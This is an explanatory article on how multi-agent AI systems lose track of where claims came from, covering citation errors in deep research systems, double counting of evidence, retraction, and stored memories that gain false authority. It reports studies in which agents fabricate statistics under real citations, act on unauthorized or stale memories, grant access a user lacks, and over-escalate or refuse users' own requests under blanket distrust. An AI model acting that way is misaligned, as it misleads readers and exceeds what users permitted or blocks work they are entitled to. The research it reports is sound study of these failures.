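It is reasonable to ask again when a subagent gives an answer without a source, but a second unsourced answer doesn't help much. If both reports give 2016, the orchestrator can't tell whether the subagents found separate sources or read the same page. If the first report had cited the publisher's page, the orchestrator would have had evidence to weigh against its own memory.

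### Citations in a text by several agents

Deep research systems are agents that search the web and write long, cited texts. Their citations are source labels that readers can see, which makes them useful for studying where labels go wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searcher agents shorten web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator puts together the final text. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the first draft.

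The usual check compares the final text with the cited web pages. It can show that a citation is wrong but not which agent got it wrong. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each sentence with only what its writer had received. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, looked for input passages that supported the sentence and then checked the citations:

- If the inputs didn't fully support the sentence, it counted as a hallucination.
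- If the support depended on passages that had no citation, the agent had relied on uncited input.
- If the inputs had citations but the sentence had none, it was uncited output.
- If the sentence had citations but not the ones that its support required, its citations were insufficient.

Human annotators labelled 50 sentences in the same way, and the judge matched their final label for 76 percent of them. The main test covered 20 research questions and up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table gives the percentage of sentences or extracts with a mistake:

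| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, word-for-word extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Planner | 22.0 | none | none |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | none | 61.6 | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents rarely make mistakes when they work on one page but often do when they combine several. Each of AI-Q's search summaries covers all the pages a query returned, while the other two systems summarize each page separately. Weak models don't fully explain the difference, because MS-Agent's one-page summaries have the fewest mistakes even though they come from GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in that system. Its researcher agents use the larger GPT-5 mini and make mistakes in nearly half their sentences. The task explains part of the difference, since an agent that sees only one page can hardly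 cite the wrong one.

The choice of model still matters. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b in every role, and 95 percent of the errors in its final texts are hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the final text back to their source. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of them in AI-Q, 52.6 percent in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator's share is high in AI-Q even though the researcher agents there make mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the final text. The tracing method also makes this result more likely, because it starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first failed test. If a researcher agent invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the error counts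 only against the orchestrator.

About 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors in final texts concerned citations, not content. In one case, a researcher noted that Berkshire Hathaway planned to keep most of its major holdings, and cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator repeated the point without the citation.

Merging notes can also attach the wrong source to a claim, which is worse for a reader than no source. A searcher in AI-Q wrote that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and other partners. None of the articles it had summarized contained this commitment. The researcher restated the claim accurately and attached the articles' addresses. The orchestrator summarized the researcher's note accurately and kept the links, so the final text cited real articles for a commitment they didn't contain.

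Vaguer wording can also hide a fabrication. Another researcher made up a procedure for scheduling server capacity in Google's cloud, complete with commands, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduled limits, leaving out the commands, which a reader could easily have tried and found to be false.

Each AI-Q researcher numbers its sources separately, so [2] can refer to a government report in one note and a company's press release in another. An orchestrator that copies sentences from both notes has to renumber the citations, or one claim will point to the other's source. Hirsch and colleagues warned their annotators not to confuse the numbers but didn't count how often the orchestrator mixed them up.

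MS-Agent avoids this clash by giving each note a unique identifier and storing the source addresses with the note. Later agents cite the identifier and can look up the sources. But the orchestrator sometimes failed to replace these identifiers with addresses, so the final text contained citations such as "Note: 02e74b", which a reader can't open. Hirsch and colleagues ignored such citations when they scored the system. In MS-Agent's final texts, 28.5 percent of the claims had adequate citations, compared with 58.7 percent for AI-Q. Some of MS-Agent's shortfall may therefore be due to sources that the system had stored but didn't show.

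Two simple changes to AI-Q helped somewhat. One gave the orchestrator word-for-word extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. The other instructed the orchestrator, in its prompt, not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of adequately cited claims from about 65 to about 70 percent without reducing the quality of the text. The standard errors were three to four points, so chance could explain some of the gain. The share of citations that supported their claims also rose, from 87.6 to 94.1 percent with the extracts and to 91.0 percent with the instruction.

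The extracts did at least as well as the notes, so the researchers' writing may add little in this system. Their most useful work may be choosing which pages the orchestrator should see.

### What delegation gains

Delegation does little harm when the orchestrator can write the brief without guessing and can recognize a good answer. On older facts, forced delegation matched the single agent's average accuracy. Coding tasks often have this advantage too, because the orchestrator can run the tests itself instead of relying on the subagent's account.

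The main benefit is a shorter main context. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* describes the trade-off with a simple model. Let N be the number of findings in a task and k the number of levels of agents, so that k = 1 is a single agent and k = 2 is an orchestrator with subagents. The expected number of findings that reach the final answer is:

```
Y = C^k · μ^(k−1) · N^(1−δ)
```

C is the chance that an item survives one summarizing step, μ is the chance that a brief stays on target, and δ describes how crowding reduces what an agent uses. The exponent on N doesn't depend on k, so splitting the work never recovers what is lost to crowding. Each added level multiplies the yield by C·μ. The measured values are 0.571 for C and 0.939 for μ, which gives about 0.54. By this estimate, an orchestrator with subagents keeps about half of what a single agent would.

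That figure is probably too pessimistic for subagent reports. The value of C comes from how often an agent mentioned a lone search result in its next message, so an agent that rightly ignores a useless result counts as having lost it.

In exchange, the main context takes in fewer items. If each item has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that no wrong item enters it is:

```
P = (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))
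```

With 400 findings and an error rate of 2 percent, a single agent has about a 0.03 percent chance of an error-free context. An orchestrator that receives 20 reports, each covering 20 findings, has a 67 percent chance, but only if a report is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding is. If subagents passed on every error, a third of the reports would contain at least one, and the orchestrator's chance would fall back to 0.03 percent. Delegation therefore protects the main context only when subagents catch errors or leave them out. AI-Q's researcher subagents, whose reports contained far more errors than the extracts they worked from, would have made the main context worse.

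The cost savings are easier to establish. An agent rereads its growing context at each step, so long runs become disproportionately expensive. The model predicts that, for the same spending, two levels deliver more findings than one once a task involves about 400 findings. Most sessions are far smaller, with a median of 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. Only 7.8 percent of the sessions used a subagent, and no subagent started its own subagents. In the sessions that used one, information passes once from the calling agent to the subagent and once back, without the long chains that repeated compaction produces.

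A fresh context can also keep evidence separate. In the invoice case, the email about kickbacks may have influenced the model's guess that someone split the payments. The orchestrator could send a subagent only the ledger rows and ask whether anything looks unusual. If the subagent also found the payments suspicious, its judgment wouldn't rest on the email, and the harness's record of the subagent's context would prove it. If the brief instead began "Someone split three payments", the subagent would start with the model's guess, and its judgment would no longer be independent.

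## Weighing and counting evidence of unknown origin

An agent that has lost a claim's source label still has to decide how much to believe the claim. Probability theory shows how losing the label makes this judgment less reliable, even if the agent reasons perfectly from the information it has left.

### One claim, two possible sources

Bayes' rule determines how much a report should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99.

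Suppose that 100 of 10,000 suppliers pay kickbacks. An auditor reports 90 percent of the suppliers that do and wrongly reports 1 percent of those that don't. That makes 90 correct reports and 99 false ones, so a report moves the odds from 100 to 9,900 up to 90 to 99. In general:

```
odds after = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)
probability = odds / (1 + odds)
```

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For the auditor it is 0.9/0.01, or 90. An anonymous tip line that names 60 percent of the guilty suppliers and 30 percent of the innocent ones has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

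Now suppose that the auditor and the tip line each cover 10,000 suppliers, and the agent's notes contain only the sentence "The supplier pays kickbacks":

| Source | Correct reports | False reports | Probability that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Tip line | 60 | 2,970 | 2% |
| Label missing | 150 | 3,069 | 5% |

The tip line produces 16 times as many reports as the auditor, so an unlabelled report probably came from the tip line. This is why the last figure isn't halfway between the other two.

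If the agent has to give all 3,219 reports the same probability, its best choice is 150/3,219, or about 5 percent. This minimizes its average squared error, and about 5 percent of the claims it rates this way will turn out to be true. But the figure is too low for every report from the auditor and too high for every report from the tip line.

Losing the labels changes which suppliers the agent reviews. Suppose a review is worth its cost if the chance of kickbacks is above 10 percent. With labels, the agent opens 189 reviews and catches 90 guilty suppliers. Without labels, every report indicates the same 5 percent chance, so it opens none. If reviews were cheaper and the threshold were 3 percent, the agent without labels would open all 3,219, including 3,030 that a tip alone wouldn't justify.

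Even the 5 percent figure depends on knowing how reliable each source is and how many claims came from it. An agent whose notes have no labels can't count the claims from each source. The mix of unlabelled claims may also shift if summarizers drop some labels more often than others. If they tend to keep "the auditor found" and cut "a tip alleges", an unlabelled claim is even more likely to be a tip.

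### One email, three reports

In the invoice case, suppose that the unsigned email has a likelihood ratio of 4 and that three subagents each read it. All three report that the supplier pays kickbacks, and none mentions the email. Starting from 1 percent, the orchestrator could do either of two calculations:

```
counted once:         1/99 × 4          =  4/99   →   4%
counted three times:  1/99 × 4 × 4 × 4  = 64/99   →  39%
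```

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is right only if the reports are independent given whether the claim is true. These reports aren't, because once the first subagent has reported the email, the other two would report the same thing whether or not the supplier pays kickbacks. Given the first report, each of the other two therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The orchestrator can't choose between the calculations by reading the reports more carefully. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with an example in which a claim has an even chance of being true and two reports, each right 70 percent of the time, both support it. The claim's probability is 70 percent if one report is a copy of the other, and 84.5 percent if they are independent. Any single answer is therefore wrong by at least 7 points in one of the two cases.

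Bara also measured the effect with a small Claude model. The model read invented memos about a company's revenue and estimated the total, which no memo stated directly. Bara then combined up to 32 estimates from the same memo as if they were independent and calculated intervals that should contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The intervals contained it 94 percent of the time with one estimate, but only 26 percent with 32. A method that allowed for the shared memo stayed between 85 and 94 percent. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, both methods reached 93 percent, so the number of estimates wasn't the problem.

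Reports from one source aren't always worthless after the first, however. A second subagent might notice that the email came from an address inside the company. For numerical estimates with equally correlated errors, Bara gives a formula for how many independent reports m reports are worth:

```
m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))
```

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. If the estimates had shared only the errors in the memo, ρ would have been 0.33 and the 32 estimates would have been worth almost three independent ones. But the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. With this included, Bara's measurements imply a ρ of about 0.81, so the 32 estimates were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

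Comparing the wording of reports is a poor way to find copies. Bara tried software that grouped similar reports and treated each group as a source. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by 0.04.

Source labels can show that two reports share an origin, but different labels don't prove that the reports are independent. Two datasets can sample the same population, and two documents can draw on a third that nobody recorded.

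According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), medical reviewers following the Cochrane Handbook should link all the reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. The study is then the unit of evidence, however many papers it produced.

### Repeated information in sensor networks

Engineers ran into double counting when they connected sensors. Suppose two radar stations track the same ship. Station A sends its estimate to station B, which combines that estimate with its own and sends back the result. If A treats the reply as new evidence, it counts its own earlier estimate again. Each such exchange increases the calculated certainty, even if neither station has taken a new measurement.

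Julier's lecture slides, *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*, describe several exact remedies. In one, every station sends its raw observations to all the others. In another, the network is a tree, with one path between any two stations, so neighbors can track what they have already exchanged and subtract it. In an arbitrary network with loops, no method using only local information can be both consistent and optimal.

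An orchestrator and its subagents form a tree, where subtracting earlier messages is enough to prevent double counting only if the agents' own observations don't overlap. If three subagents open the same email, they hold duplicate evidence before they send any messages.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, is a way to combine estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. For a single quantity, such as the distance to a ship, it changes the usual formula by adding a weight w. The v's are variances, or average squared errors:

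```
if independent:           1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂
covariance intersection:  1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂     with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1
```

The software picks the w that gives the smallest v. Because the two weights add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself returns the same estimate with the same variance. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that the method never understates the error, however the estimates are correlated, as long as the original estimates don't understate theirs.

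The drawback of covariance intersection is that it ignores real confirmation. When two estimates have variances of 1 and 4, the formula for independent estimates gives a combined variance of 0.8. Covariance intersection gives 1, because it keeps the better estimate and discards the other. It makes more use of both estimates for positions on a map, where one sensor may be accurate from north to south and another from east to west. Even then, in an example from Forsling and colleagues, the variance is twice what it would be if the estimates could be treated as independent.

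Julier extends the method to probabilities of any kind by taking a weighted geometric mean. For two agents' odds this is:

```
odds = odds₁^w × odds₂^(1 − w)
```

The method returns 4 percent for the three subagents, each with odds of 4/99. That is correct if they all relied on one email, but the method would also return 4 percent if three employees had independently written three emails, when the right answer would be 39 percent. The method also doesn't account for reliability. It takes each agent's odds at face value, so if a subagent mistook a tip for an audit finding, the mistake would carry through to the result.

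### How citations built an unfounded authority

Even in scientific papers, which cite their sources, claims can gain support that the evidence doesn't provide. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers.

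Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they gave for it. These citations formed 220,553 chains from paper to paper that supported the claim. Greenberg then used a ranking method similar to those of search engines to identify the ten most authoritative papers, all of which endorsed the claim. Only four contained original data on whether patients' muscle had the protein. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data.

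The number of citation chains grows much faster than the evidence. If a review cites four studies and ten later papers cite the review, they add 40 chains but no data from new patients. Greenberg calls this amplification. In Greenberg's study, 63 percent of all the chains passed through one review that had no data of its own on the claim.

Authors also cited selectively. Four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to original data, and six papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim received the other 6 percent. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so authors weren't just favoring a well-known group. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supporting statement also acknowledged the critical findings, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

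Other citations misstated what a paper had found. One study detected neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found the precursor in only a few fibers of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 chains of supporting citations. Some citations also dropped hedges. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first.

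Greenberg tested how the belief spread, not whether it was true, and had to use judgment to classify what each paper claimed. Greenberg also studied only one case, chosen for its importance to patients. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same distortions in the literature on a type of lung surgery, and *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* uses a similar network to examine figures on food and water.

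Labels don't protect readers who never follow them, but they let Greenberg trace 220,553 chains back to a handful of studies, years after the papers' writers had stopped checking the sources. If the papers had repeated the claim without citations, as an agent's unlabelled notes do, nobody could have traced it to those studies from the papers alone.

### When a source is withdrawn

Suppose that the sender of the kickback email writes again and withdraws the allegation. The agent has reached several conclusions by then, and each arrow below shows what it used:

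```
email                   →  the supplier pays kickbacks
ledger                  →  three payments fell just under the limit
payments + email        →  someone split the payments on purpose
kickbacks + splitting   →  recommend suspending the supplier
```

The agent can follow the arrows to find the consequences. The kickback claim has lost its only support. The guess about splitting has lost part of its support, and both it and the recommendation need another look. The payments don't depend on the email, so they stay as they are.

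Without the arrows, the agent has four sentences about one supplier, and none of them mentions an email. It could search by topic, but it would find the payments as readily as the allegation. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for checking whether an agent's memories are still valid, makes the same point about travel plans, noting that a change of destination can cancel an itinerary but a later conversation about trains doesn't.

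Double counting makes retraction even harder. To withdraw a source, an orchestrator divides the odds by that source's likelihood ratio. If it counted the email three times and reached 39 percent, it has to divide the odds by 4 three times to get back to 1 percent. If it doesn't know about the repeats, it might divide only once, which leaves it at 14 percent with the email still counted twice.

The correct result is 1 percent, not zero, because losing the evidence for a claim doesn't make it false, and the agent may have other grounds for believing it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models can make this distinction. In one task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. It was then told that the chosen candidate no longer had priority. When that candidate also had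 the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same, but average accuracy across ten models fell from 100 to 46.7 percent. When the answer should have changed, accuracy was 93.1 percent. A short written explanation before the answer raised accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 percent in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same.

These were fairly small open-weight models, and larger ones may do better. But they were given all the evidence, so an agent needs more than labels to retract well. It has to work out what the remaining evidence supports, which it can't do without knowing which evidence supported which claim.

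A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores the reasons for each belief. When a reason fails, the system updates the beliefs that depend on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapted the idea to agents' memories. For example, when a hotel turns out to have no rooms, their software marks the agent's memory of available rooms as replaced, then follows the recorded links to the recommendation and the booking plan that relied on it. The software keeps the old text because the agent may need it to explain a past decision.

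On 300 questions, the full system gave 3 wrong answers, compared with 11 when it didn't follow the links, a difference that chance could explain. Following links mattered less in this test than usual, because each case had only six old memories and the model usually saw the new evidence directly. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand. Working them out from ordinary text remains an unsolved problem, which is a reason for the agent to record them when it draws the conclusion.

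### The price of distrusting everything

An agent becomes less accurate if, as a precaution, it treats every unlabelled claim as if it came from a poor source. In the example with the auditor and the tip line, this would lower the figure from 5 to 2 percent, even though 5 percent already allows for the chance that the claim is only a tip.

The error grows with the share of good sources. If the auditor covered nine suppliers in ten, the best estimate for an unlabelled report would be 18 percent, but the agent would still use 2 percent. About 93 percent of the true reports would come from the auditor, and the agent would treat them all as tips. This case is probably closer to an agent's situation than an even split, because many unlabelled claims in a real summary are ordinary facts from tools.

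Counting each source only once has a similar drawback. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were unrelated, but only one if they were copies. In intermediate cases, they were worth 1.7 or 1.3 independent reports.

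The prompts stated how closely the reports were related, so the models could have worked out the correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost perfectly when the errors were unrelated. When Shao and colleagues told them to count each source once, they obeyed and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. The right amount of discounting therefore depends on information about the sources.

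If an agent can still reach the evidence, checking an unlabelled claim before an important decision is better than discounting it. But the agent has to check selectively, because rechecking every sentence in its summary would repeat the work that the summary was meant to save.

Distrust is not always the cautious choice either. An agent that discounts the statement "A manager approved the three payments", which would clear the supplier, will keep suspecting an innocent company. If the user's instruction not to contact suppliers without asking has also lost the label showing who gave it, an agent that treats it as a doubtful claim is more likely to send the email.

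## How agents act on claims that have lost their source

An agent can estimate how likely it is that a supplier pays kickbacks, but whether it may suspend the supplier depends on the claim's authority, which is separate from its truth. In the calendar example, the calendar shows a free slot but not whether the user wants it booked. A claim can also have authority and be false, as when a user mistypes their own address and gives the agent permission to use it.

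### How a stored claim gains authority

Many agents save short notes, called memories, for use in later conversations. Zhan and colleagues define a false authority upgrade as a memory for which

```
Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ*(p, H))
```

- H is the original history and p is a claim in it.
- ℓ*(p, H) is the label that p should have, given who made the claim in H and whether the user endorsed it.
- Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that label ℓ permits.
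- m is the memory that the agent stored from p, and Π̂(m) is the set of uses that the memory implies.
- ⊈ means "is not contained in".

An upgrade therefore happens when the memory implies any use that the source didn't permit. In the Seattle example, storing a third party's report as "The user lives in Seattle" is an upgrade, even if the user does live there.

Zhan and colleagues built a test called AuthMem-Bench from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and phone companies. They added seven kinds of claims to each, which gave 350 pairs of histories. In each pair, the user states the claim in one history, while in the other it comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion. The two histories are otherwise identical. Both are followed by the same request, which leaves out the detail in the claim, so the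 agent can get it only from memory. The agent should use the detail if the user stated it and is prohibited from using it otherwise.

Seven models wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model upgraded at least one unauthorized claim, recording it with more authority than it originally had. The remaining combination stored no unauthorized claims. On average, the models upgraded 17.8 percent of the unauthorized claims, kept 8.2 percent with their limits intact and omitted 74.0 percent, so about two thirds of the unauthorized claims they stored had been upgraded.

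The same models kept 61.5 percent of the claims the user had stated. The histories in a pair differ only in the source, so the source must have influenced what the models stored, even though they usually left it out of the stored text.

Models rarely made the calendar type of mistake, turning an option that a tool had reported into the user's own decision in 2.4 percent of cases, compared with 39.1 percent for turning third-party reports into facts about the user. The first rate was low mostly because the models dropped the options, and they turned 59 of the 84 they kept into decisions.

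Omission also hid upgrades elsewhere. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something the model had to store, upgrades rose to 55.8 percent. Adding an instruction to preserve who said it and whether the user had agreed cut upgrades to 9.9 percent, and the models kept nearly the same number of claims. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models, but one of their results suggests that instructions matter at least as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average upgrade rate under the seven ordinary sets of instructions, at 30.4 percent, and the lowest under the source-aware instruction, at 0.6 percent.

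### What an explicit label changes

To see what agents do with such memories, Zhan and colleagues skipped the writing step and gave seven models the relevant memory directly. The table shows how often the agents used the claim, depending on whether its source allowed this:

| What the agent saw | Prohibited actions | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
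| The bare claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The bare claim with the strictest label on every item | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The bare claim with its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in the wording and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row had to be nearly equal because both histories in a pair leave the agent with identical text. Agents acted on about half of these claims when they could have asked the user.

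Correct labels cut prohibited actions to 5.8 percent of cases without reducing permitted ones. Most of these violations came from GPT-5.4 mini, which still took the prohibited action in a third of cases. The other six models averaged about 1 percent.

However, the labelled prompts also explained what each label allowed. "Authorized" meant that the user had stated or endorsed the claim. "Attested" marked an assistant's assertion, which couldn't establish what the user wanted. An "unendorsed" claim couldn't supply a detail for a protected action until the user confirmed it. The prompts that attributed claims only in prose had no such rules, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test the rules without labels. Some of the drop from 40.5 to 5.8 percent may therefore be due to the rules rather than the labels' format.

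Giving every item the strictest label makes the two histories in a pair identical again, with both marked "unendorsed", so agents refuse the user's own wishes as often as a stranger's. The reason for using the strictest label is that one doubtful source might have influenced the whole summary. But in a long run, nearly every stretch of history includes some tool output, so the label would apply to nearly everything. In the invoice case, the user's instruction about suppliers would get the same label as the allegation because of the unsigned email.

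Labels therefore have to differ from claim to claim, and Zhan and colleagues automated the task of assigning them. After one model had written the memories, Qwen3.7-Max read them alongside the full conversation and picked the message that had established each one. Ordinary software then labeled each memory according to that message's role, as authorized if it came from the user, attested if it came from the assistant and unendorsed if it came from a tool.

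These labels matched those of a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 98.7 percent of 4,453 memories. That figure overstates the labels' reliability, because four fifths of the memories came from the user. Of the 898 that did not come from the user, the predictor wrongly marked 26, or about 3 percent, as authorized.

Over the whole process, from writing the memory to acting on it, the labels reduced prohibited actions from 59 of 350 cases (16.9 percent) to none. Permitted actions hardly changed, at 139 without labels and 140 with them. The 350 cases come from only 50 conversations, so Zhan and colleagues estimate that the true rate of prohibited actions with labels could still be as high as 7 percent. The labels also could not restore what the memory writer had dropped, including 94 of the 350 claims the user had stated.

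In the invoice case, a rule based on roles alone also can't distinguish the kickback email from the ledger rows, because both reached the agent as tool output and would be "unendorsed". Zhan and colleagues note that a developer could give trusted tools a separate label.

### Confident wording and stated sources

An agent without explicit labels has to judge a claim by its wording. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested which features of the wording matter. An agent decides whether a user called Alice may open various files. Its choices are to grant access, deny it or escalate the request to a person. Alice is really a "viewer", the lowest level, but the agent's memory contains some version of the claim that Alice is an administrator. The table shows the share of requests that five models wrongly granted:

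| Wording in memory | Wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% for all five models |
| The same, according to "the system of record" | 81% for all five |
| The same, as something a user states | 79–81% for four, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 81% for four, 68% for Llama 3.1 70B |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0–40% |
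| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0–1% |

The 81 percent depends on the mix of requests, so the exact figure has no wider meaning. Naming a source, even one that Kwon had made up, rarely changed the result, while most expressions of doubt did. Naming a source also rarely mattered in a test with project budgets, though "probably" had less effect on some models there. When Alice really was an administrator and the memory confidently gave a lower level, all three models tested refused every legitimate request, so they weren't simply inclined to grant access.

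The word "reportedly" did little to stop agents from granting access. In the explanations Kwon read for these decisions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out in 18 of 19 cases that nobody had verified the clearance but granted access anyway, which shows that a model can correctly describe a source as weak and still act on it.

These models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5 percent of requests across three hearsay phrasings, including "reportedly", but GPT-5.4 mini wrongly granted 41 percent.

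Kwon also tried keeping the confident claim and adding a note that nobody had verified it. Claude Sonnet's wrong grants fell from 77 to 18 percent, but those of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 didn't fall. When the stored clearance was correct, the note also led Claude Haiku to escalate 74 percent of the requests it should have decided. Because "never verified" worked so well in the table, Kwon suggests that doubt has to be part of the claim, since a model can ignore a note beside it. However, the two tests used slightly different wording, and the effect seems sensitive to such details.

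An explicit instruction not to trust the memory, and to escalate any decision that depended on it, stopped all the wrong grants, but it also made every model escalate every request when the memory was correct. Like the strictest label, the instruction worked by stopping the agent from using its memory.

Agents decided correctly once they had a reliable second source. Kwon gave three models access to a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, and told them to check the memory against it. The models made no wrong grants and escalated nothing. They followed the directory even without a warning about the memory. But the prompt called the directory authoritative, and its entries were always right, so the test doesn't show whether agents can choose between two doubtful sources.

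### Facts that have gone stale

A memory can also mislead an agent when everyone told the truth. In another of Kwon's tests, someone truthfully says early in a conversation that Alice has become an administrator, but she later loses that role. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, then store information from the conversation.

When the same conversation included the change, both products updated the memory, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened in a conversation the agent never saw, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's memory and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

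Keeping a date doesn't solve this by itself. Mem0 recorded that Alice became an administrator "around June 19, 2026", which remained true after she lost the role, but it didn't record when anyone had last confirmed that she still had it. LangMem stored "last week", which is wrong when the agent reads it a month later.

Agents can fail even when they have the newer information. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an old memory, found that models could recognize a memory as outdated and still not use the updated belief. They were also easily misled by questions that took the old information for granted, such as "Which files should Alice get as an administrator?" when Alice is no longer an administrator.

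Permissions go out of date in a similar way, but with worse consequences, because an agent that misses the message withdrawing a permission can do something wrong even without a new false claim.

### Does it help to name the source?

The two studies' results on attribution seem to conflict. Putting the source into the sentence reduced prohibited actions by about ten points in AuthMem-Bench but usually made no difference in Kwon's tests.

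Much of this depends on which source the sentence names. "A user states that Alice is an admin" gives the agent little reason to doubt the claim. AuthMem-Bench used phrases such as "a third-party report says", which are closer to Kwon's hearsay phrases. Kwon's hearsay phrases did reduce wrong grants, from 81 percent to between 27 and 54 percent depending on the model. The effect of attribution in AuthMem-Bench also varied widely around the average. Attribution cut the prohibited use of suggested preferences from 48 to 19 percent, but the prohibited use of procedures from outside documents fell only from 59 to 54 percent.

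The tests also call for different judgments. Kwon's agent has to decide whether Alice is an administrator, so confidence in the claim is at least relevant. In AuthMem-Bench, the claim may well be true, and the agent has to decide whether it is allowed to act on the claim. More confidence in a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle wouldn't entitle the agent to change the user's profile.

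The results suggest that models follow a stated rule about what they may do with a claim more reliably than they infer one from a description of its source. Kwon's note that a claim was unverified contained no rule, and some models ignored it. Every model obeyed the instruction to escalate, but that rule applied to all memories alike. AuthMem-Bench's labels stated a rule and distinguished between claims, and only they prevented most prohibited actions without blocking permitted ones. This inference rests on two studies that used different models and tasks, but a direct test would be fairly easy to run.

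### From stored memories to compaction

Both studies concern memories that an agent carries into a later conversation. Their findings about how agents act should also apply to compaction within a run, because it makes little difference whether a memory product or a compaction step wrote an unlabelled sentence in the context window.

The rates at which labels disappear are less likely to carry over from memory notes to compaction summaries. Memory notes record short facts, while compaction summaries describe work in progress and have more room for context. In Hu's tests, memory notes lost an "unverified" mark much more often than summaries did. In AuthMem-Bench, the actions also depended on a single remembered detail and half the cases were unauthorized by design, so the 50.3 percent does not estimate how often working agents act without authorization.

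AuthMem-Bench's labelling method would also need changes, because some harnesses put the compaction summary into a user message. A predictor that traced a claim to that message would mark the claim as authorized, whatever its original source. The harness would have to label claims before compaction or keep the original messages for the predictor to read.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a test that is closer to repeated compaction. A model updates a memory using only the previous version and a block of new messages, without seeing the older messages again. The message histories cover purchasing, computer security and financial trading, and include permissions that change over time. In one history, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer and later narrows this to lunches. An accounting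 record then happens to list the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model writes the broader category into the memory, and the agent orders refreshments.

Agents carried out 1.3 percent of the unauthorized requests when the model wrote a free-text memory from the whole history at once, and 14.9 percent when it updated the memory block by block. With structured records updated block by block, the rate was 27.7 percent. Each of these records listed its sources, but a record can cite the right approver and still misstate what that person approved.

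Cerruti and colleagues also tested whether the memory caused the error. When a structured memory wrongly showed a permission, the agent used that permission in 99.0 percent of trials. After they replaced the memory with a correct one, the agent did so in 1 of 390 trials. Changing the model that acted made almost no difference.

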